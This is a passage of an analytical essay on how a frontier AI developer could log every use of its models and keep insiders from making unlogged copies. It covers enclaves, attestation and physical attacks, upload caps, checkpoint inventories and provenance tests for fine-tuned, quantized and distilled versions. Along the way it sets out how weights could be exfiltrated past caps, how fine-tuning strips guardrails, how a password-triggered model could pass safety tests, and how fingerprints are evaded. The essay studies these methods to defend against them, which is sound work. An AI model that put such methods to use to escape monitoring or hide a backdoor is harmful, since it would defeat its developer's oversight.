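The log also has to keep what these systems discard. Apple deletes each request after answering it, removes identifying details and leaves general-purpose logging out of its servers. CORDE doesn't log replies to the user, since a user is entitled to his own answers, but those replies are the evidence if the user is an insider planning a crime. A developer could keep hashes for customers and full text for staff, as long as that rule is built into the approved image and nobody can change it from outside.

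Finally, the system has to withstand someone who doesn't mind getting caught later. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider won't cheat if its users could find out, because it would lose their trust. This is plausible for a company that sells a privacy product, but a person close to seizing power may not care what an auditor finds next month.

The servers in Apple's design have no remote shell or debugging tools, even for staff dealing with an outage. A system that logs insiders' use needs the same restriction, because an engineer who could open a shell inside the enclave could run the model from there.

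### What logging costs

Shiina and colleagues measured how much time CORDE's log adds on one Nvidia H100 accelerator. They gave an agent 723 tasks that involved simulated services such as Amazon and Spotify, once with the log and once without. The average task took 154.34 seconds with the log and 153.66 without, a slowdown of 0.44%. Each task made about 19 calls to outside tools, and each log entry took about 43 milliseconds.

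Logging one entry before the computation and another before the output would add about 86 milliseconds, which is 17% of a half-second request but only 0.14% of a one-minute one. Chat services tend to show an answer as the model writes it. If the enclave had to log the whole answer first, users would see nothing until the answer was finished, so the enclave would probably have to log and release the text in batches.

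Logging capacity looks adequate. CORDE's log handled about 877 entries a second, each with a kilobyte of text. Ten million uses a day would average 116 a second, or 232 entries a second at two entries per use, although peaks would be higher.

These figures don't include the overhead of confidential mode itself, because the accelerator was in that mode for both sets of tasks. The researchers used a version of vLLM with a patch for confidential mode, which suggests that the ordinary version performs worse there, but their comparison can't show by how much. The model was also small enough for one accelerator, whereas frontier models run across tens of chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of the connections between chips out of their design. The H100 is also no longer Nvidia's newest design, and Apple's service on Google Cloud uses the later Blackwell generation, according to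 Nvidia. The 0.44% figure is good evidence that logging adds little overhead, but the overhead of the whole arrangement for a frontier model remains uncertain.

### The developer owns the machines

A developer may own the servers and employ the people who guard them. Enclaves are meant to protect against a hostile administrator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything on the machine outside the enclave, but they list physical attacks among the remaining risks.

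Researchers demonstrated this risk in autumn 2025, when they used physical access to a server to break the enclave protections on current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also defeated the attestation of Nvidia's accelerators, because that attestation depends on the processor's enclave. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice named after the attack, lists three recent generations of its server processors as affected. Two attacks published shortly before had affected an older generation.

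Intel replied that its enclaves are still not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position and said it planned no mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. There was no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside research.

Neither reply promised a repair. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by someone at Ritual, which builds on enclaves, argues that updates can't remove the weakness from existing hardware. Progress has mostly come from checking who has the machine. An ordinary attestation can show that a processor is genuine, but not whether it is in a guarded data centre or somebody's basement. Intel has proposed letting data-centre operators sign a statement that they control a particular processor, but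 the tools had not shipped when the post appeared.

Apple has gone further with its own servers, photographing their components in high resolution before sealing them, fitting tamper switches, and having an outside observer monitor the checks when the servers reach the data centre. For Google Cloud, it keeps a permanent record of every server in the fleet and requires attestations from at least two independent vendors for the parts that could leak users' data, so forging one vendor's attestation isn't enough. A weight-key service could adopt both the record and the two-vendor requirement, and refuse any machine that isn't on the record.

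Apple spreads requests across servers so that one compromised server can read only a small portion of them. A model developer lacks this advantage, because an attacker may need to succeed only once to take the weights. Anyone who obtains the key or a readable copy never needs an attestation again. The key service will have recorded the release, and comparing its records with the list of servers that were due to start might reveal an extra one, but the copy may already have been moved elsewhere by then.

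Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that recommends enclaves with protection against physical attacks for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. Intel and AMD say their enclaves don't protect against attacks like this one. Reuel and colleagues list tamper-resistant hardware among the field's open problems, so a developer can't simply buy hardware that solves the problem.

The proposal is still valuable, because otherwise every engineer with root access to a serving machine can copy the weights from their desk. Under the proposal, an insider would have to exploit a software flaw, control the approval process, or physically tamper with a server, which is hard to do unnoticed in a busy data centre. Renting the servers would help further, because the guards would then work for another company. The proposal helps least against a chief executive whose company owns the building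 and who can order the guards to let someone in.

### What a valid attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that a key certified by the manufacturer signed a particular set of hashes. If nobody has broken the hardware, a genuine processor started software matching those hashes. If the image checks the model's files, as CORDE's does, the attestation also identifies the weights.

Attestation doesn't prove that the software is free of flaws. The hashes cover what the machine loaded, so they don't change if an attacker exploits a bug an hour later. Attestation also doesn't prove who has the machine, who typed a request, or that the log will still exist next year.

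Releasing keys only to machines that log also can't show that the log is complete. If everything works, the log records every run inside attested enclaves with approved software. This guarantees a complete log only if nobody runs the weights anywhere else. A machine with a plaintext copy of the weights doesn't need a key to run them, so it never sends an attestation for anyone to check.

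## Ruling out copies of the weights in the clear

Suppose a developer has 3,000 copies of a model and encrypts 2,999 of them. An insider who wants an unlogged run will use the unencrypted copy, and he can duplicate it as often as he likes. Once somebody else has the weights, the developer can't revoke them the way it could change a leaked password.

A thief with a copy of the weights needs little else to run it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND lists two other requirements: computing power, and knowledge of how the model's layers fit together, which the thief might infer from the weights. RAND estimated that the computing costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens. At that price, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost less than $25, although the thief would still need access to enough chips.

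### Training and the first save

During training, each accelerator holds a slice of the weights in its memory. At intervals, every machine writes its slice to storage, and the slices together form a checkpoint. If the cluster has no special protection, an engineer with root access can copy the slices from memory or storage.

From the first save, each machine encrypts its slice of the checkpoint before writing it, so no plaintext file reaches the disk. If training crashes, the machines have to pass the key service's checks before they can load the checkpoint and resume.

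The slices in memory remain readable because the training program has to adjust every weight. Protecting them would mean running the whole cluster in enclaves with approved software. This is probably harder for training than for serving, because researchers change training code so often. An engineer could add one line that saves a second, unencrypted checkpoint, and a reviewer would have to spot it. Anthropic said in April 2026 that human review in its shared codebases covered most of the important code used directly in model development, but only some research code.

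### An inventory of checkpoints

A training run that lasts 90 days and saves every hour produces 2,160 checkpoints. At 2 terabytes each, they take up about 4.3 petabytes, and more if they include the extra numbers needed to resume training. The developer will probably delete most of them.

An inventory would list each checkpoint by its hash, with the location of every copy, the people who approved it, and the date of any deletion. An auditor could then hash the files in a storage system and look them up. A file that isn't on the list is an undeclared copy, and an entry without a file means a copy has gone missing. The inventory needs hashes of both the plaintext weights and the encrypted files, because encrypting the same weights twice with different keys produces different files.

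An insider can defeat a search for known hashes by changing one weight or saving the file in another format. The auditor could look for large files that nobody has accounted for, but one extra checkpoint would add less than 0.05% to the 4.3 petabytes. Deleting old checkpoints promptly makes an extra one easier to find. Numbering checkpoints also helps, because a gap reveals a missing one, but only if it was saved through the program that assigns the numbers. The inventory can be incomplete in the same way as the log, since it lists only declared copies.

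### Evaluation, serving, partners and backups

After training, the developer sends copies of the weights to evaluation teams, research clusters and the servers that answer customers. Every machine that loads the weights holds them unencrypted in memory, unless it uses an enclave.

The most useful control is to give fewer people the weights file. RAND observed that most work with the weights doesn't require reading all of them out, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. An evaluator could then give the model a thousand tasks without being able to save the weights.

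For people who do need the file, Anthropic requires a second employee's approval. The approver might see a request to debug a crashed server, but he can't easily check whether the server has crashed or what the requester does once she has access. People with standing access may not need approval at all, and the same may be true of automated accounts, such as a program that moves checkpoints to long-term storage every night. Anyone who can edit that program can use its access, so changes to it should need approval too.

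Anthropic also has controls that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its "security perimeter". That perimeter presumably includes parts of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where Anthropic serves its main models. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that the attack surface grows as it adds computing from providers whose security is uneven. The storage controls also depend on the people who can edit them. Anthropic automatically tests new infrastructure code for violations of security rules, such as letting two machines exchange traffic when they shouldn't. Those tests should catch mistakes, but an engineer who can change both the rule and the test can get around them.

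Backups can sit on disconnected drives for years without anyone looking at them. If the developer encrypts them and keeps the key elsewhere, it can later make all of them useless, including any it has lost, by destroying the key. But if it accidentally destroys its only key, it loses the model. Somebody will want a spare key or a plaintext copy in a safe, so the inventory has to include both.

### How long two terabytes take to leave

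Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights are much larger than most things a company wants to keep secret. It suggests capping the total data that leaves the servers, so that an attacker who controls every server still can't get the weights out. In the simplest version, a separate device on the outgoing line counts the bytes and stops the traffic at the cap.

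Take a developer whose models give ten million answers a day, at about two kilobytes each. That is 20 GB of legitimate traffic. If the cap is 40 GB a day, a thief who doesn't want to disrupt the service has 20 GB a day to use:

2,000 GB ÷ 20 GB per day = 100 days

Without a cap, a connection of 10 gigabits per second could move the same file in 27 minutes. If the transfer takes a hundred days, the security team has a good chance of noticing it, and the developer may have a better model by the time it finishes.

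The cap works less well for a bigger business. A billion answers a day produce 2 terabytes of legitimate traffic, and a cap with the same proportional margin would allow someone to copy the weights out in one day. The cap is better suited to training and research clusters because they don't serve customers. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

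A cap on each server's outgoing data does little, because 10,000 servers could each leak 200 MB without standing out. Caps on each site have a similar weakness. If five sites hold the weights and each has 20 GB a day to spare, a thief with access to all five can take a fifth of the weights from each and finish in 20 days. This is a strong reason to store the weights at few sites. A thief could also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, or hide parts of it in the model's ordinary answers, though those answers still count toward the cap. Carrying a drive out of the building would avoid the network entirely.

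The developer also has to exempt its own transfers from the cap. Sending a new model to three cloud partners moves 6 terabytes, far above the cap, and the staff who operate that route could send a fourth copy elsewhere. If the route accepts only encrypted files and its operators can't get the key, the fourth copy is useless to them. Anthropic publishes no figures for its bandwidth limits and claims only that they make a large theft slower and easier to detect.

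### Proving that memory is empty

When a machine leaves the scheme, for example because the developer moves it from serving to general research, an auditor will want to know that no weights remain on it. Ordinary deletion isn't enough to show this, because it often just marks the space as free. Cryptographers have a stronger test called a proof of secure erasure.

The auditor fills the machine's memory with random data, then sends a fresh random number and asks for a hash of that number together with all the data. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine working alone can compute the hash only if it has kept all the data, which leaves no room for the weights. The fresh number has to come last, or the machine could compute the hash as the data arrived and keep none of it. At 10 GB per second, filling the 640 GB of memory on eight 80 GB accelerators takes 64 seconds, and filling 30 TB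 of disk takes 50 minutes.

The auditor has to know how much memory the machine really has. Solid-state drives have spare capacity that ordinary software can't see, so destroying the drives may be simpler. The auditor also has to disconnect the machine from everything else, or it could store the random data elsewhere and keep the weights. Even a perfect result covers only that machine at that moment, and would be the same if somebody had copied the weights to another machine the day before.

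### RAND's levels and what developers claim in 2026

RAND's report is more than two years old, but people still use its five security levels as a common scale. Thiergart (2025) summarized some of them in *Security*, a talk to AI safety researchers and policy people. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop organized cybercriminals or insider threats, and level 5 is meant to stop a nation-state that has made the developer a priority target.

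Thiergart co-leads a group trying to make level 5 possible. In May 2025 she estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with some perhaps starting on level 4 and others well behind. She also said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops. A key service can't control a plaintext copy there. These were her own impressions, and practice may have changed a good deal since.

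In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Anthropic designed its protections against criminals, other non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders", but not against staff who can get access to the weights. It said in February that defending against those staff would take more security investment than it had yet made. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report kept the exclusion and added that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. The report lists ten controls, but the public version redacts caveats on six of them without saying which six.

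Controls such as a second approver or a slow connection can obstruct anyone, including insiders. But Anthropic doesn't claim they protect against an engineer who can request access for an afternoon, and she is among the people best placed to make a plaintext copy.

The company reduced this group in 2026. In April it began a security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary, and it later moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says one result was fewer human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It doesn't give the number before or after, so the cut could have been, for example, from 500 accounts to 50 or only from 500 to 450.

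### Staff access at OpenAI

In a November 2026 story carried by The Indian Express, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had been warning the company's leaders about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said the company kept most of its code in one shared repository. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, and that employees often modified those tools and did not always test the changes for security problems.

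OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders as well as outside attackers. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository doesn't contain the weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters's sources said that a senior executive had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

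The story is fairly good evidence that many people could read OpenAI's code, but it doesn't show that many people could copy the weights. OpenAI's reply is specific on that point, though an outsider can't check it. Still, broad access to the code makes a leaked copy of the weights easier to use. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers also got into the repository in July, with the help of an Anthropic model.

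Insiders sometimes steal from AI companies. Reuters reports that in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. Those documents were far smaller than a model's weights and easier to take out unnoticed.

### Whether confinement is the only way to monitor inference

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* claims that confining weights to a few sites may be the only chance to monitor inference. There is a good case for this, because running a frontier model takes only tens of chips, whereas training one occupies a very large cluster for a long time. A million chips could form about 31,000 groups of 32, and inspectors can't easily tell which model a group is running. They would have to watch every group if the weights could be anywhere, but could concentrate on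 four sites if the weights were only there.

The claim looks strongest for small-scale use. Three hours on 32 chips is 96 chip-hours, which could easily go unnoticed among a large company's ordinary work. Once a plaintext copy has left the known sites, there may be no practical way to find a session like that.

For large-scale use, "only" seems too strong. Running thousands of copies of a model at once takes thousands of chips and the electricity to run them, and inspectors can look for both without knowing where the weights are. They wouldn't learn what anyone had asked the model, but they could discover that somebody was running something undeclared.

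Confinement alone is also not enough, because an engineer at one of the four sites could run the model on a research cluster that isn't connected to the log. A developer that sells through three clouds may also need dozens of data centres to serve its customers, and each one adds administrators and equipment to check. The claim therefore seems roughly right about secret use by a few people, as long as the developer also controls what happens inside the sites.

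### Copies older than the scheme

Suppose a developer starts a perfect scheme on January 1, with encrypted checkpoints, a full inventory, strict bandwidth limits and erasure proofs. In December, an engineer may have taken a copy home on a drive. If she never connects it to the company's systems again, everything the scheme records from January onward will be the same whether or not she took it. Evidence that is equally likely either way can't change the odds:

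P(old copy | new records) = P(old copy)

If the developer thought in December that there was a 5% chance of such a copy, a year of flawless access logs should leave its estimate at 5%. Storage and network records from December might lower the estimate, but only if that logging was already on. Re-encrypting the official weights would not affect an unencrypted copy already on a drive.

The developer can train a new model from scratch inside the scheme, since its weights did not exist in December and could not have been copied then. The old copy will then fall behind newer models, and it may lose most of its value to somebody competing with them. But it will still help with a biological weapon as much as it did on the day the engineer took it. If the developer builds the new model by further training the old one, the engineer has the same starting point. A developer can therefore rule out older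 copies only for models that it trained from scratch after the scheme began.

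## Fine-tuned, distilled and quantized versions

Any change to the weights, however slight, changes their hash, so an access log that identifies models only by hash cannot link an altered model to the original. Developers constantly make new versions of their models to teach them a task, run them more cheaply or fit them on smaller machines. They rarely do so to conceal anything.

### How people make derivatives

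Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples and moves most of the weights slightly. An adapter does a similar job without touching the original weights. It is a pair of small matrices, A and B, whose product the serving code adds to one of the model's large matrices, W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains 67 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the adapter contains 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. At that ratio, an adapter for a trillion-weight model takes up about 8 GB. A log entry that gives only the hash of the original weights would be accurate but would omit the adapter that makes the model stop refusing.

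Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, and works best when the models all derive from the same parent model. Pruning deletes the weights or layers that seem to contribute least. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely.

Distillation trains a separate model, the student, on what a teacher model produces. According to LawAI, a research group on law and AI, the term used to mean training on the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. People now also use it for training on a teacher's answers or written reasoning, and sometimes for using the teacher to score the student's work.

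| Derivative | What survives | What the maker needs | Is making it a use of the parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy or adapter | Nearly everything, though often not the refusals | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes them for customers | Yes, as a training job |
| Merged model | Usually much of what each parent could do | The weights of every parent | Not if the maker simply averages them |
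| Pruned copy | Most abilities after light pruning; retraining recovers some of the rest | The weights | Only if the maker runs or retrains the model |
| Quantized copy | Nearly everything at 8 bits; less predictable at 4 | The weights | Only if the method runs sample text through the model |
| Distilled student | Whatever the training data covers, up to the student's capacity | The teacher's outputs | Each answer is, but training the student isn't |

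Averaging two weight files, or rounding every number in one, doesn't run the weights on any input, so it isn't a use. A complete log of uses could therefore omit that an engineer had made a 4-bit copy. Running the copy would be a use, but only someone who knew the copy existed could check that the log included it. So a developer needs to record how its models were made as well as how they are used.

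### A trillion weights at 4 bits

A simple 4-bit scheme stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7. For the weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.06, the program divides the largest magnitude, 0.70, by 7 to get a step of 0.1. It then stores the step and the rounded multiples 1, −7, 3 and 1, which the serving code later turns back into 0.1, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. An ordinary computer can convert a whole model this way, one piece at a time.

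One trillion weights at 16 bits take up 2 terabytes, so they need at least 25 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. At 4 bits they take up 500 GB, which needs seven. Storing one 16-bit step for every 128 weights brings the total to about 516 GB, which still fits on seven accelerators but leaves little room for the text the model is processing. Eight accelerators, a common size for a single server, leave about 124 GB. Using fewer accelerators would make hidden use harder to spot in computing records, and a thief who can smuggle out 20 GB a day would finish in about 25 days instead of 100.

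The amount of ability lost to rounding depends on the task. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran over 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models for *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* and found that 4-bit weights did about as well as 8-bit versions. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) found larger losses in *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?*, which tested five Llama and Qwen models on very long inputs and outputs. Accuracy fell by about 0.8% on average at 8 bits, but by as much as 59% at 4 bits. With one 4-bit method, the largest Qwen model lost little accuracy on a task where the largest Llama model lost 32%.

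These models are older and mostly much smaller than today's frontier models. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in November 2025, is a better guide to what is possible at full size. It has about a trillion weights, and Moonshot trained it to work with most of them at 4 bits. A copy that an insider rounds overnight would not have had that training, so it might lose some ability on long tasks, but it would probably still be good enough to be worth running secretly.

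### Routine fine-tuning can remove the guardrails

Forethought warns that any fine-tuning could produce a model that violates the developer's specification, and that technical staff often fine-tune models for research. An insider who wants a model that never refuses can therefore make one from a model he is allowed to work on, instead of obtaining an official one, and his fine-tuning job will look like those of other staff.

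Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, removed the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the model's refusals, though less. Models have changed a great deal since then. An engineer with the weights would also face fewer obstacles than those researchers, who used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers, which the company could monitor.

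Forethought suggests logging all fine-tuning, or automatically testing each new model against the specification, but concedes that someone might fine-tune a model to pass the test. For example, they could train it to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a password, so a tester without the password would see a well-behaved model. If the log included the training data, a reviewer could look for the password examples, but could easily miss ten of them among 50,000 ordinary ones.

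Another suggestion is to fine-tune guardrail-free models only when a particular evaluation needs one, and perhaps delete them afterwards. This seems the more useful idea, because it leaves fewer such models to guard. But deleting a model doesn't delete quantized copies already made from it.

Forethought also worries that fine-tuning a model already in wide use could remove its guardrails or add a secret loyalty to one person. It recommends dividing the work, for example by having different teams write the specification, turn it into training data and train the model. That would suit a production model better than research, where one person often does all three in an afternoon.

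### Distillation through the front door

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and others had it write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

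Anthropic made a larger accusation in June. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reports that the company, in a letter to two US senators, attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators at Alibaba's Qwen team, through 25,000 fake accounts. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is unremarkable for one customer, so the pattern appears only when somebody compares many accounts.

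The state-run Global Times replied with *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian says that distillation is a standard technique and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and says developers routinely distill their own models into cheaper ones. Its complaint is about the fake accounts and the breach of its terms, which Tian's point doesn't address.

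Anthropic has the traffic records, so its counts deserve some weight even though outsiders can't check them. It has given much less evidence of how much the exchanges improved anyone's model, and it has an interest in the answer because it uses these cases to argue for export controls on chips.

These exchanges passed through the gateway, and the records let Anthropic trace some accounts to specific researchers. A complete log can therefore help identify who collected the training data. But once the student model exists, its owner can run it anywhere, and the teacher's log doesn't record those runs. Anthropic also says such students are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

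According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement on high-risk agentic evaluations, which cover coding, cyber offence and biology. Even the DeepSeek campaign, the smallest of the three, collected fifteen times that many exchanges, though an exchange may be much shorter than a full transcript.

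An employee could collect 10,000 transcripts without any fake accounts. At 100 KB each, they would total 1 GB, far less than the weights, so a limit on outgoing data designed to stop a 2-terabyte file would let them through. The employee might not meet Anthropic's definition of an attacker, which thezvi quotes, because it requires unauthorized extraction that circumvents controls. thezvi would also worry most about distillation in the case of the contractors who got a key to Mythos Preview.

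Anthropic's main defence against distillation is to give users less to train on. It shows them summaries of a model's reasoning, and on Fable 5 it also uses a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, to paraphrase passages of 50 to 500 tokens that the model writes between tool calls. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic tested these defences by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced how much the models improved at coding and cyber offence, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass. According to the report, making distillation harder also makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

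### Does a derivative inherit the duty to log?

The simplest rule is that if a developer must log every use of a model, it must also log every use of anything made from that model. This is clearly right for a lightly tuned copy, because the copy can do nearly everything the original can, and the tuning may be what makes it dangerous. Exempting models after a certain amount of change would be worse, because an engineer could keep training a copy until it qualified.

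The rule is more awkward for a small student model. Suppose a developer trains one on 50,000 logged answers to sort customers' complaints into twelve categories. The student contains none of the teacher's weights and can't plan anything. Logging its every use forever would probably cost little, but it would be a waste. Yet a student of the same size, trained by the same method on 50,000 transcripts of successful hacking, might deserve the same care as its teacher.

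A sensible compromise is to require logging for the student until tests show that it lacks the abilities that made the teacher worth logging. Anthropic's second condition, improvement on high-risk evaluations, would be a reasonable test. Someone could evade the volume condition by dividing the work into batches of 9,000. Whoever trained the student shouldn't decide whether it is exempt, and any further training should restore the requirement.

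Synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote for use in training, makes it hardest to decide which models count as descendants of another. A new model might learn from 15 trillion tokens, of which another model wrote 300 billion, or 2%. The public web also contains a lot of AI-written text, so a rule applied literally would make nearly every new model a descendant of nearly every popular chatbot, including competitors' models. The rule has to cover only data that somebody deliberately generated for training. Even then, it's unclear whether a new model counts as a descendant if the older model only graded its answers.

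That answer matters little for the largest models. A new frontier model needs a complete log because of its capabilities, regardless of which models it was derived from. Inheritance matters mainly for untested models, where it works well as a default. LawAI argues that distillation policy should focus on illegitimate access and warns that badly targeted rules could harm American developers. A narrow internal logging rule avoids most of that danger because it forbids nothing.

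### A registry of parents and children

To apply the rule, a developer has to know which models came from which. A registry gives every model a number and lists its parents, the method, the person responsible, and hashes of the weights, code and training data. A short one might look like this:

| Model | Parents | How staff made it | Must they log its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Trained from scratch | Yes |
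| 2 | 1 | Fine-tuned never to refuse | Yes, inherited |
| 3 | 2 | Quantized to 4 bits | Yes, inherited |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | Averaged | Yes, inherited |
| 5 | 1 | Small student trained on 50,000 answers | No, after tests |

Model 3's hash has nothing in common with model 1's, but anyone can follow the chain from one to the other. If an investigator later discovers a flaw in model 2, she can use the registry to see that models 3 and 4 need checking too. A long training run can have one entry with numbered checkpoints, so the table doesn't need thousands of extra rows.

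Weights alone don't fully identify what a user talked to. According to ai.rud.is, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has more classifiers blocking its answers. A log that recorded only a hash of the weights could not distinguish the two.

*10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5 less helpful to people building competing models. On about 0.03% of traffic, the company would change the prompt, add steering vectors (numbers that shift the model's activations) or fine-tune the model slightly, without telling the user. After criticism, Anthropic apologized for making the changes invisible. Each log entry therefore needs to identify any adapter, steering vector and classifier settings along with the weights.

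An auditor can check some of the registry by repeating the steps that made the models. Simple rounding or averaging always gives the same file if the program and settings are the same, so she can remake model 3 from model 2 and compare the hashes. She usually can't do this for fine-tuning on many chips, where small differences in the order of additions change the result.

Like the inventory of checkpoints, the registry contains only what people declare. A developer can make undeclared versions less useful by refusing to load unregistered weights, using the same hash check that an enclave makes at startup. But an engineer with a plaintext copy of the weights can make a derived version and run it on an ordinary machine. The only evidence that it came from the original is then in the model itself.

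### Recognizing an undeclared child

If an auditor finds a large unlisted file on a research machine, she can compare its weights with those of known models. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Training starts from random numbers, and the units inside a layer could end up in any order without affecting the model's answers. Two models from separate random starts have no reason to share an order. The test shuffles one model's units many times and checks whether the shuffled copies resemble the other model as closely as the unshuffled version does:

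p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

Here T is the number of shuffles and k is how many of them match at least as well as the original. If none of 99 shuffles does, p is 0.01, so unrelated models would give such a result at most 1% of the time. The tests were run on all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair, including heavily fine-tuned ones.

An auditor who compares 1,000 files with 100 known models makes 100,000 comparisons, so a 1% threshold would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and she needs a far stricter one. An insider can also defeat this test by shuffling the units himself, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first matches units by how they respond to text. It lacks the first test's exact error guarantee, but it still works after shuffling and even after individual layers are retrained. They also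 used it to identify which parts of Llama 3.1 8B had been kept when it was pruned to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

These tests don't detect an ordinary distilled student, because they count a student trained from its own random initialization as independent. They also require both sets of weights, and an auditor won't have the weights of a hidden copy.

Tests that use only a model's outputs need less access. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares how often a suspect model agrees with its supposed parent with how often unrelated models agree with that parent. On more than 600 models of up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. That accuracy is enough to justify starting an investigation but not dismissing an employee, and it may not carry over to frontier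 models, which are hundreds of times larger.

A developer can identify descendants of its model more reliably by using its own training records. Models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training, and a descendant keeps some of this pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo against the order of the original training data. In all but six cases, the chance that an unrelated model would match that order so strongly was about one in a hundred million or less.

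They also tried to identify a model from text alone, which matters more here because an insider is unlikely to let anyone query a private copy. One method worked on a few hundred tokens, but it required repeating the last part of the original training, such as the final 1%, with the data in a different order, which would be expensive for a frontier model. Another method avoided the retraining but needed several hundred thousand tokens, more than most suspicious documents contain.

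Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give a particular answer to a secret question. Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves such fingerprints in place, but *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes deliberate attacks that completely evaded ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. An insider who can read the list of secret questions might not need such attacks, so someone outside the teams that handle the weights should choose the questions and plant the answers.

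## Comparing computing and energy use with the log

Someone who runs a hidden copy of a model in a developer's data centre can keep it out of the access log, but it still uses chips and electricity. An auditor could therefore add up the work that the chips are supposed to have done and compare it with the work they could have done. The sum is easiest in accelerator-hours, where one accelerator-hour means one accelerator available for an hour. For any site and period:

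capacity = logged inference + declared training + declared research + idle time + remainder

The remainder is whatever the records don't explain. It includes any hidden use and any errors in the other terms, and the total alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

### Measuring each term

Capacity is the number of accelerators multiplied by the hours in the period. It depends on an honest inventory, because a server missing from the inventory is left out of both the capacity and the use counted against it. The scheduler's records show how many accelerators each training or research job reserved and for how long, which may be more than the job used. Counters built into the accelerators show which ones were idle.

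Logged inference is the hardest term to estimate because the log counts tokens, not hours. Writing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses, so a model that uses a trillion weights needs about two trillion operations per token. But the time this takes depends on how busy the chip stays. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that chips can run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of their maximum speed, depending on the hardware, the code and the kind of work. An auditor can instead measure tokens per second on a test server, but conditions on the real servers will differ.

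| Source of error | What happens | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | A server reads the weights once for all the requests it is handling together | Each token takes more accelerator-hours on a quiet night than on a busy afternoon |
| Input length | The server has to process a long document before it writes the first word | A count of output tokens understates the logged work |
| Caching | The server saves its intermediate results for text that many requests share, and skips that work next time | A count of input tokens overstates the logged work |
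| Failed jobs | A training run that crashes has to repeat everything since its last checkpoint | The finished model accounts for fewer hours than the chips spent |

For catching an insider, overestimating the computation used by logged requests is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the server processes 10,000 tokens of instructions once and then reuses the result. If the auditor counts the full processing for every request, the log appears to account for chip hours that the logged requests never used, and an insider can use those hours undetected. Underestimating causes false alarms, and after enough of them people stop investigating.

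### A site with 100,000 accelerators

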